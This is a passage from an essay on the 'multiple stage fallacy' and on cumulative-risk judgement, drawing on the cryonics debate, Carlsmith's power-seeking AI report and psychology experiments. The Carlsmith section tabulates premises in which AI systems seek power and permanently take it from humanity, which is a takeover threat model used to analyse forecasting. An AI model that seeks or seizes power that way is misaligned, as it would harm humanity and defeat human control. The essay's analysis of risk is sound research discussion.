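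Yudkowsky also chose the case because the forecast had failed. Fortune (2016) reports that Silver's team had compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose support faded. The same six stages would have given good forecasts for both.

### A long chain of conditions for revival

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman reports that acquaintances had guessed the chance of revival at one in two and at less than one in a million, without giving reasons. He decided that a 1 in 33 chance would justify the cost, then listed about 30 things that could go wrong.

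Much of the list concerns whether a frozen brain will survive. Humanity must not die out, society must not collapse, the cryonics company must stay in business, and no one can let the body thaw. Later steps require that people develop the technology for revival and want to use it.

Kaufman answered Yudkowsky in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had explained this in a footnote. For example, his figure for the company's failure was the chance of failure given that society had not collapsed. He also gave a low chance that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

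On optional stages, Kaufman said he saw only one likely route to revival, scanning the brain and simulating it. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are toxic. He admitted that his first version had leaned towards failure in one respect, because its several categories for "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure. He had since corrected this. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before building the model.

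Kaufman conceded that conditioning is hard, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why. On Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and staying frozen successfully. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would also make it more likely that someone had developed a way to revive people. The commenter doubted that anyone could adjust 30 probabilities for every such explanation.

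Still, a long list of stages doesn't always produce a low probability. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman compares his estimates for 24 steps with those of five other people. Kelly's gave the highest chance of success, 65%, and Kaufman's gave the lowest, about 1 in 1,500. The other four results were 20%, 11%, 4% and 2%.

Kelly must have given each step, on average, about a 98% chance of success. The largest disagreement was over whether current methods of freezing preserve enough of the brain. Kelly put the chance that they fail to do so at 0%, while Kaufman, who had read a neuroscientist's description of the damage, put it at 95%. That difference alone makes their final answers differ by a factor of 20.

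Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the list was a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He said he could make success look almost certain by grouping all the ways to fail into one or two categories and listing the ways to succeed in detail. Another commenter replied that it would be better to unpack both sides than neither.

Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often estimate how many people will complete a process, such as a purchase, by multiplying the share who get through each step. He thinks this works much better than guessing the overall share. A forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time". A business can measure each step on thousands of customers, but nobody has such data for frozen brains or civilisations.

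### Is it a fallacy at all?

Other defenders point out that the chain rule is a theorem. The mistakes Yudkowsky describes are all in the inputs, so a critic has to say which input is wrong. Some commenters on his post worried that the word "fallacy" would let people dismiss an estimate just because it has many stages.

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else use it, which goes further than his diagnosis. His advice would make sense if people could not correct their inputs, or if their direct estimates were reliably better, but neither the Trump case nor the cryonics case shows either. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, likewise argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is preferable. He adds that an argument with few premises can hide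 how many conditions it requires, and that some outcomes do require many.

### Stages with a common cause

Carlsmith's report has become the main test case for the charge that multiplying many stages makes probabilities too low. It estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, using six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith originally reached 5% but raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

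Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the method in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will tend towards a final answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had given six-step and three-step versions, and Soares noted that 5% lies between those two percentages.

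This is weak evidence that the number of steps produced the 5%. Carlsmith's estimates for the six premises ranged from 40% to 95%, and his three-step version also gave about 5%. But he deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement doesn't show that the number of steps had no effect. Soares's own estimates are a more direct example. His quick estimates multiplied to 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he had not fully avoided the bias.

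Soares explains the bias by suggesting that one cause may drive all the stages. If events have already passed through two or three surprising stages, the same cause will probably help them through the rest. The later probabilities should then be so high that splitting the remaining stages into smaller ones would hardly lower the product.

Carlsmith agreed that such causes matter, but replied that arguments differ in how conjunctive they really are. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a tiny probability, and its parts are almost independent. In other cases, a forecaster should make the common cause a separate premise. For Trump, a forecaster could have estimated the chance that he was a very effective campaigner, then his chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't.

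A forum post about AI forecasts argues that the main error is underestimating how closely the stages are linked, and that overlooking alternative routes matters less. It compares a forecaster to a trader who bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet seemed unrelated. Likewise, early stages that surprise a forecaster are evidence for the views of people who expected them, even if the forecaster can't see what those people understood.

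The post's evidence is the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his premises. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give high probabilities to others. The post's author puts almost no trust in the statistical test, partly because the correlations are not independent of each other. The pattern also doesn't show that any reviewer underrated the links between stages. A reviewer who is more worried about AI may give higher probabilities throughout, even if every reviewer has conditioned perfectly.

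A later exercise, which Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, produced a gap between a product and an overall estimate. The forecasting company Good Judgment put his premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records:

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan strategically by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
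| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their medians. We would expect this gap if Yudkowsky's charge were right, but a similar gap can appear when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people estimate two stages. One gives 90% and 30%, another gives 30% and 90%, and the third gives 30% for both. The median for each stage is 30%, and the product of the medians is 9%. But if each person multiplies their own two estimates, the results are 27%, 27% and 9%, with a median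 of 27%. A researcher testing for the bias has to compare each person's product with that person's direct estimate.

The forum post also cites *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how an ideal reasoner would assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such a reasoner learns to give high probabilities to theorems that an efficient procedure generates, however hard they are to prove. It still does this when it takes further statements as given. From these two results, the post concludes that if a simple procedure generates a series of statements consistent with what the reasoner already accepts, and the reasoner takes all the earlier statements as true, its probability for the next one approaches 1.

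"Humanity survives century n" could be such a series. The theorem supports raising the later probabilities, but it describes only the long run, so it doesn't determine how high the probability should be at the sixth stage, or even the thousandth. Conditional survival probabilities that approach 1 also don't guarantee any chance of surviving forever. If the risks are 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on, that chance is zero.

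### Making an event look likely by listing alternatives

The same reluctance to use extreme numbers can make a probability too high. If an event can happen in many different ways, someone who gives each way a little too much probability will greatly overestimate the chance that the event happens at all. For example, a person who won't go below 1% for any of 100 independent ways will end up with at least a 63% chance that one of them happens. People seldom do this calculation explicitly. More often, they call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it can happen in many ways, and leave the impression that it is therefore likely.

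Any argument that an event requires many stages is also an argument that many things could prevent it. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, saying that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of his premises is false. Soares objected that this doesn't remove the bias. If someone gives each of six ways to be safe a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones fail, they will conclude that humanity has a 63-in-64 chance of being safe.

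Soares suggested comparing the case for catastrophe with a conjunctive case for survival. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, so this example also includes stages that aren't necessary. The comparison still shows how much an estimate depends on which outcome is assumed to require every stage.

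For long-run survival, the two errors can reinforce each other. Suppose someone lists 20 independent dangers and gives each a 1% chance of ending humanity in the coming century, because 1% seems small. Their estimate of the total risk for the century is then 18%. Yet Hellman's figure for asteroids is about one in a million a century, 10,000 times lower than 1%. If they then use 18% for every later century, they will repeat the error each time they multiply.

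An optimist can make the opposite mistake by treating Shulman's reasons for expecting a safe future as alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Protection against disease doesn't remove the danger of nuclear war, and a system that enforces treaties doesn't stop an asteroid. Humanity may need several of these protections together, so a long list of them doesn't by itself make safety likely.

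### What remains of the charge for survival claims

The objection that some stages are optional does not apply when the stages are periods of time. To survive through the year 3000, humanity has to survive through 2100, 2200 and every other year before then. The objection could apply to a claim that some civilisation will exist in a billion years, because a new one might arise after ours had ended. It also applies when someone divides the future by achievements, for example by assuming that humanity must form a world government before it settles other planets.

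The other two parts of the charge still apply. Max Harms, another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates both with a year-by-year estimate in a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Bentham's Bulldog had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, and defended the method by saying that each stage was conditional on the others. Harms answers that people can say this without really imagining the world they are conditioning on. In his example, someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI in 2093, given that it has survived every year until then. Knowing little about 2093, they choose 99% as a reasonable default. If they choose 99% for each of a hundred years, they get a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

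In this example, the bias makes catastrophe look likely, which is the reverse of the usual argument. The person has also ignored that decades of survival would be evidence of a lower risk. The Beta(1, 99) model, which accounts for this, starts from the same 1% a year but gives a 50% chance of catastrophe instead of 63%.

Conditioning on earlier survival becomes harder as the number of periods grows. A forecaster can imagine what surviving one more century would imply about humanity's institutions or technology, but has almost no idea what surviving 5,000 more would imply. Conditioning also doesn't always raise the estimated chance of survival. If humanity is still here in 2200, it will probably have weapons that don't exist today, and a forecaster who leaves them out may set the later risks too low.

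The reluctance to use numbers near 1 also does more damage as the periods get shorter. Suppose a person thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, but refuses to give any single period a survival probability above 99.9%:

| Length of each period | Average needed per period for 90% overall | Highest product the person can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A century | 90% | 99.9% |
| A decade | 98.95% | 99% |
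| A year | 99.895% | 90.5% |
| A month | 99.991% | 30% |
| A day | 99.9997% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The person can express their belief using decades, and just barely using years. Merely switching to months forces them to give humanity less than a one-in-three chance of surviving the same century.

AGB's doubling rule suffers less from this problem because it uses so few periods. But it gives each period a 50% chance, so its answer is the same as the one Soares's formula predicts for someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step. The 50% need not come from caution, though. Assuming an unknown constant hazard gives the same figure for each doubling, and that figure already takes into account survival through the earlier periods. Someone who chose 50% because they had no idea what to say about such distant times would have no comparable reason to trust the product.

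## How people combine probabilities over many periods

Yudkowsky's complaint about multiplying stages concerns the numbers people multiply. But even with the right numbers, people can go wrong if they estimate the product instead of calculating it. Psychologists have studied this by telling people the probability of each component, or letting them learn it, and then asking about the whole series. People usually overestimate the chance that everything will go well in a short series, but many underestimate it when risks build up over years.

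### Bets on seven draws

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
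| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

The player puts each marble back before drawing again, so the draws are independent. Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven tries. In both comparisons they chose the less likely event.

Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk in each of seven centuries. Betting on seven reds in a row, with a 90% chance of red each time, is like betting that humanity survives all seven. Betting on at least one red in seven tries, with a 10% chance each time, is like betting that it doesn't. People overrated survival in one comparison and underrated catastrophe in the other, which is the same mistake. The choices don't show how large the mistake was, because the chances in each comparison differ by only about two percentage points.

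In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people to estimate the chance that the arrows on three spinners would all stop in the black. The correct answer was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the spinners. Fewer than half of the participants consistently gave the combination a probability no higher than that of its least likely spinner, and even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Fischhoff also presented the spinners as a lottery and as a chain of risks from a waste site (a leak, exposure to the chemicals, then illness). In every version, many people misunderstood how the probabilities combine.

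Fischhoff points out that people judge very small probabilities badly, which is a reason to break an unlikely event into a series of likelier ones. But people also judge the probability of a whole series badly, which is a reason to ask about the event directly. Multiplying the component probabilities on paper avoids the second problem, provided those probabilities are right.

Findings from marbles and spinners may not carry over to centuries of human history, each of which happens once and affects the next. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) used both repeated and unique events, with and without causal links between them. People's strategies varied with the situation, but all of them led to overestimates, so the error is less likely to be peculiar to games of chance. With causally linked events, though, the correct answer depends on how much each event raises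 the chance of the next, so the size of an overestimate is harder to establish.

### Whether experience and memory aids help

People might overestimate the chance of a series of events because they don't know the chance of each event well enough. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested this with 29 students at the University of Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course. The students watched a computer draw 40 marbles from each of five boxes, then judged the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box and of drawing particular kinds from two boxes at once. Twenty-seven of them repeated the whole procedure.

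| Judgements about two boxes | After 40 marbles per box | After 80 marbles per box |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct answers | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Average overestimate, in percentage points | 18 | 17 |
| Share of conjunction errors | 49% | 50% |

A conjunction error is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. With more experience, the students got better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but their estimates for the pairs stayed just as far above the correct answers. Their judgements of single boxes had also become more accurate, so not knowing the individual probabilities can't be the main cause of the overestimates.

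A memory aid worked better. In a second experiment with 41 students, about half could see on screen their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged pairs. They overestimated the pairs by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the others, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the correct answers, compared with 0.38. They also made conjunction errors less often (41% against 58%), but that difference could have been chance.

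The aid did not help everyone. In the last round, eight of the 20 students who had it made conjunction errors in fewer than 10% of their judgements, while six made them in more than 90%. Those six also gave the most consistent answers from one round to the next, so they seem to have been following an incorrect rule. For survival claims, these results favour writing down the probability for each period and multiplying them explicitly, since better evidence about each period won't correct errors in how people combine them.

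### Risks that build up over years

In everyday life, people more often face a small risk many times than a few large risks once each. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, used this to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s. Only about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But a person who makes 800 trips a year makes 40,000 in 50 years. If every trip carries the same independent risk, that person has about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

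Slovic and colleagues gave these figures to 79 people, most of them students. One group saw the risks per trip, and the other saw the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 10% of the first group expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the second group expected to wear one more. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the first group and 78% of the second.

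The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from the time span, because the group given per-trip figures also read that seat belts were not worth the effort, while the other group read that they were. Participants also reported only what they expected to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

In *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) asked people to work out how a risk accumulates. In *Understanding cumulative risk*, McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009) report that only half of those participants realised that the chance of avoiding pregnancy falls the longer a couple relies on a contraceptive. The others thought it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. Those who knew it fell often underestimated how fast. They also missed how much a small difference in yearly risk matters in the long run.

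In 1997 James Doyle extended this work to natural disasters. In one of his questions, a house has a 0.5% chance of damage each year, and people estimate its chance of escaping damage over periods from one month to 50 years. According to McCloy and colleagues, a quarter of participants didn't recognise that this chance falls steadily as the period lengthens, and the share was half for contraceptives. Only two of the participants who did recognise this used the correct method.

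The most common methods in this group underestimated the chance of survival. Some people subtracted a fixed amount for each further period. Others multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years and subtracted the result from 100%. For the house, that gives a 75% chance of escaping damage for 50 years, close to the correct 78%. But with a yearly risk of 10%, it gives a 0% chance of getting through ten years, when the correct figure is 35%. When Doyle asked for the chance of at least one disaster, some people gave answers above 100%.

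An average can hide opposite errors. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, found that estimates of cumulative flood risk fell into two clusters, one severely too low and the other moderately too high. The people who underestimated the risk also took more risks when choosing insurance. Suppose the correct figure is 40%, and half the people say 5% and half say 55%. Their average is 30%, which looks like a mild, widespread underestimate, although nobody gave an answer near 30%. Reporting only the average of long-run survival estimates could mislead in the same way.

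### Following the survivors, or showing the total

McCloy and colleagues found a simple way to improve these judgements. In one of their problems, 30% of villagers catch an eye infection each year, and participants work out how many of 1,000 villagers will escape it for three years. The correct numbers are 700 after one year, 490 after two and 343 after three. Someone who subtracts 300 each year ends up with 100, and someone who thinks the number stays constant answers 700.

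About half of the 37 participants were asked how many of the people who had escaped infection so far would also escape it in the next year. The rest considered all 1,000 villagers at every step. Across three such problems, participants who followed the survivors averaged 22 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.4 for the others. Whether the problem used percentages or numbers of people made no reliable difference.

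Following the survivors uses the chain rule, with a conditional survival probability at each step. So people can learn to combine periods correctly when the question leads them through it. But the problems were easy. They had only three periods, round numbers and the same stated risk every year, and they didn't require anyone to imagine what surviving the earlier periods would imply about the later ones, which is the hard part of using conditional probabilities to estimate survival.

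Researchers can also show people the total risk and how it arises. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this approach on the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers recruited 1,592 Americans and analysed the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their home. In the study's example, 4% of a community has the virus, and the chance that at least one of ten dinner guests has it is 40%. One group saw a chart of that total, a second saw a series of pictures explaining it step by step, a third read a personal story about catching the virus, and a fourth saw the chart with part of the story.

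The chart alone lowered people's concern by about five points on a 100-point scale. Concern was higher after the story than after the chart alone, and weaker evidence suggested it was also higher after the step-by-step pictures. Yet people's estimates of the risk did not differ reliably between the groups. People could accept the figure without worrying about it. A few weeks later, neither concern nor estimated risk differed reliably between the groups.

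The 40% comes from adding ten risks of 4%. If the guests' infections are independent, the correct figure is about 34%, because adding counts a dinner with two infected guests twice. The figure would be lower still if some guests lived together, since their infections tend to coincide.

### Dividing a budget among existential risks

The multiplication also affects how people should spend money on reducing risk. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether 2,072 American participants recognised this, using three versions of one task. Each participant played the head of an organisation with $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters that threatened humanity. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much its probability would fall if the whole budget went to preventing it. Their goal was to minimise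 the chance that any of the three would happen.

Because humanity has to survive every danger, the value of spending on one danger depends on how many times it multiplies the chance of surviving that danger. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, which makes the overall chance 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% only doubles it, to 3.2%, even though that is a gain of 40 percentage points instead of five.

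Elga and colleagues prove a general rule for this task. Each danger has a ratio, which is the chance of surviving it divided by the amount that the full budget would add to that chance. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Once spending raises that ratio to the next lowest, the two dangers should share the money, and so on. If money works equally well against every danger, the least survivable one comes first.

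For example, suppose the chances of surviving three dangers are 30%, 50% and 70%, and the full budget would add 20 percentage points to any one of them. The chance of surviving all three starts at 10.5%. Splitting the budget evenly raises it to 15.9%, while spending it all on the worst danger raises it to 17.5%.

Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread with entropy, which is zero when all the money goes to one danger and 1.10 when each of the three gets a third. In the version that 783 people completed first, average entropy was 0.83 for the best allocations and 1.03 for the participants' own. People gave more money to dangers that money could reduce more, but they responded much too weakly to the chance of survival. The researchers fitted a simple model to both sets of allocations, and the weight on survival was 0.97 for the participants' and 3.63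 for the best. The weights on how much money could reduce a danger were much closer, at 2.39 and 2.98.

Rewording the task did not help. One version, with 797 participants, described chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. Another, with 492 participants, also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival probability, which is almost all people need to rank the dangers. In that version, 59% of participants failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions, and those who passed still allocated the money no better.

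The experiment tested how people allocate money, and participants weren't asked how likely humanity was to survive all three dangers. Someone could correctly multiply the three survival probabilities and still not see which spending would raise the product most. Others may have spread the money because they were cautious or wanted to be fair. The results therefore don't show whether people's credences in survival are too high or too low, but they do suggest that people don't naturally think about the product. Elga and colleagues propose showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its overall risk, so that they don't have to work it out. They also want to repeat the test with policymakers, and note that real spending usually achieves less with each further dollar.

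### Anchoring, averaging and noise

Tversky and Kahneman attribute errors in judging the probability of a series of events to anchoring. People start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it far enough. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product of eight numbers. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Anchoring on the probability of surviving one period would make long-run survival seem too likely, but the theory doesn't specify how far people adjust, so it can't be used to predict a specific estimate for a long chain.

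Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005), in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk*, suggest that people's motives also affect how they judge cumulative risk. This could matter for human extinction, which few people want to think likely. But people also overestimate the probability of a series of marble draws, where they have little reason for wishful thinking.

Another account is that people average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Nilsson and colleagues tested a version that gives 80% of the weight to the less likely event. For events with chances of 50% and 80%, this average is 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. The formula predicted answers better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students without a memory aid, but for only 10 of the 20 with one. If every period has the same survival probability, someone who averages will give that probability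 as the chance of surviving the whole span, however many periods there are. Some of Doyle's participants answered this way.

Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, argue that people switch between averaging, adding and similar shortcuts because multiplying mentally is too demanding. In their task, a product passes through four independent steps on a production line. If the chances of an error at each step are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, adding them gives a total risk of 8%, close to the correct 7.8%, while averaging gives 2%. Adding works well until the total risk reaches about 20%, and then increasingly overstates it. In three experiments, people consistently got the right answers only when addition was the correct method.

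Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, offer a different explanation, in which people reason correctly but with random errors. A person estimates a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, and misreads each example with probability d. If the true probability is P, their average estimate will be:

(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. However small P becomes, the average estimate never falls below d.

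The accounts differ most over long chains. Suppose the risk is known to be 1% in every century, and take d to be 5% for illustration:

| Centuries | Correct chance of survival | Averaging | Adding the risks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 90% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 0 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% | 0 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99% | 0 | 5% |

These are extrapolations, since Bar-Hillel's bets involved seven draws and Doyle's questions stopped at 50 years. But both averaging and noise would lead people to give nearly the same answer for a million years and a billion, like the answers AGB called "eerily similar". Similar answers don't confirm either account, because someone who is very unsure of the risk can reasonably give them too.

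Most of the evidence for choosing between the accounts comes from pairs of events. In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and more than 85% of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller". The standard explanation is that the longer description resembles Linda more closely. But Costello and Watts cite experiments by Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people made the same error just as often about aliens they knew nothing about. People also made it when one statement was about Linda and the other was about someone else. The error therefore doesn't require a vivid story.

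Neither averaging nor noise fits all the results easily. Averaging predicts conjunction errors at least half the time, yet for some pairs the rate is only about 10%. The original noise model predicts them at most half the time, so it can't explain the 85% rate in the Linda problem, and Costello and Watts had to extend it. Nilsson and colleagues add that if noise were the main cause, students whose answers varied more should have made more conjunction errors, but the correlation between the two was close to zero.

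### When the chances are unknown or linked

Bar-Hillel's marbles, Fischhoff's spinners, the boxes in Basel, the production line and the dangers in the budget task all have fixed, independent chances. Multiplying the stated probabilities therefore gives the correct answer, and researchers can measure how far people's answers are from it. The calculations for seat belts, contraceptives and floods also assume independent risks, though real drivers, couples and houses differ from one another.

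Differences in risk between people can make a reasonable answer look like a mistake. Suppose a contraceptive fails for 10% of couples in the first year, because half the couples have a 2% yearly risk and the other half 18%. If the risks stay constant, a couple who don't know which half they belong to have a 48% chance of avoiding pregnancy for ten years. Multiplying together ten yearly chances of 90% gives 35%. A researcher using that formula would conclude that someone who answered 48% had underestimated the cumulative risk.

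The risk to humanity is far more uncertain than the risks in these experiments, so the size of the errors can't be used to correct survival claims, for example by lowering every direct estimate by 17 percentage points. But some of the mistakes would be mistakes under any model. Some of Shaklee and Fischhoff's participants believed that survival was more likely over a longer span than over a shorter one within it. Adding years can never raise the chance of survival, and it leaves the chance unchanged only if there is no risk in those years.

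Someone whose direct estimate exceeds the fixed-risk product has therefore not necessarily combined the periods badly. Christiano's high estimate, for example, came from the prospect of a very stable civilisation, not from averaging the risks of separate centuries. But someone who is certain that the risk will stay at 1% a century can't use that prospect to justify giving humanity a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries.

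## How answers change when a question is split or rescaled

In the experiments with marbles, floods and contraceptives, researchers gave people the probabilities, and people only had to combine them. Someone who estimates how long humanity will last has to come up with the probabilities too. Splitting the question changes what that person thinks about, so the answer can change even if they multiply correctly.

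### Random error in the parts

People who answer the same question twice often give two different probabilities. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for how much of this random error carries over from the parts of a split question to the combined estimate. Depending on the parts, the combined estimate can be more or less reliable than a direct one.

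Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability that a law will pass, which depends on who wins the next election. They give the government a 50% chance of winning, and the law an 80% chance of passing if it wins and 40% if it loses. The weighted average is 60%. If each of the three estimates is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the average is off by only about 8 points. But if the two conditional estimates were 95% and 5%, the average would be off by about 11.5 points, because an error about the election would matter much more.

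*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments on this kind of splitting. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event, and repeated the questionnaire so researchers could measure how stable their answers were. The split estimates were more stable and more accurate. Combining several answers reduced random error and made the final probabilities less extreme, which improved accuracy because the direct answers tended to be too extreme.

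Survival estimates don't get that second benefit, because a product of survival probabilities is lower than any of them, whereas a weighted average always lies between the estimates that go into it. Multiplying the probabilities for many periods therefore makes the answer more extreme.

Random error also builds up when per-century estimates are multiplied. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving ten centuries, or about 93% for each, and a person's direct estimate for the whole span is typically off by 5 percentage points. Multiplying their estimates for each century will be equally reliable if those estimates are typically off by about 3 points and the errors are independent. If the error is the same in every century, it can be only about 0.9 points, or 0.1 points for a hundred centuries with the same 50% overall chance. Shared errors seem likely, since someone who misjudges how well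 governments control dangerous weapons will probably do so for every century.

Splitting can still be worthwhile when a direct guess would be very poor. *Judgmental Decomposition* covers quantities that people estimate by multiplying parts, such as a country's petrol use, which can be worked out from the number of cars and the petrol each one burns. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. New experiments, with 280 people and 1,078 estimates, gave the same pattern across ten problems. When the answer was not extreme and uncertain, splitting often made estimates worse.

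Splitting a question helps most when the answer is an unfamiliar, very large number, probably because a direct guess can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A direct guess at a familiar number is already fairly good, and each extra part can add error. The chance of surviving a million years is uncertain and may be extreme, but splitting may not help there. People can estimate a country's petrol use from its number of cars, which they know more about, but nobody knows more about the 5,000th century from now than about the whole span.

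The closest test of splitting by time used language models instead of people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. A prompt to split the question by time lowered the score by 0.008 and a prompt to split it into component events raised it by 0.007, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

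Splitting also didn't consistently lower the forecasts, although Yudkowsky's charge might lead us to expect that it would. The average forecast was 45.3% with the plain request, 43.7% after splitting by time and 46.0% after splitting by event. But the questions ran for weeks at most, so there was little reason to multiply a long chain of probabilities.

### Listing causes with and without numbers

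Splitting an event by its causes can raise its judged probability. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is:

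P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. A more detailed description of the same event can have more support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. Suppose "humanity dies out by 2100" has a support of 1 and "humanity survives" has 19, which gives a 5% chance of extinction. If naming nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other causes doubles the support for extinction, the judged probability rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. Naming ways to survive would have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky was objecting to this effect when he called Kaufman's long list of ways for cryonics to fail a trick.

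Listing causes can also lower a judged probability. Karmarkar and Kupor found this in 13 experiments and called it the unlikelihood effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and ran six more. In the main scenario, everyone has a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. One group reads that a single kind of flea causes all the infections. The other reads about seven kinds, each responsible for a small share, such as 8% or 10%. Both groups then rate the likelihood of infection on a slider without numbers. The correct answer is the same for both groups, but people who read about seven kinds give lower ratings on average.

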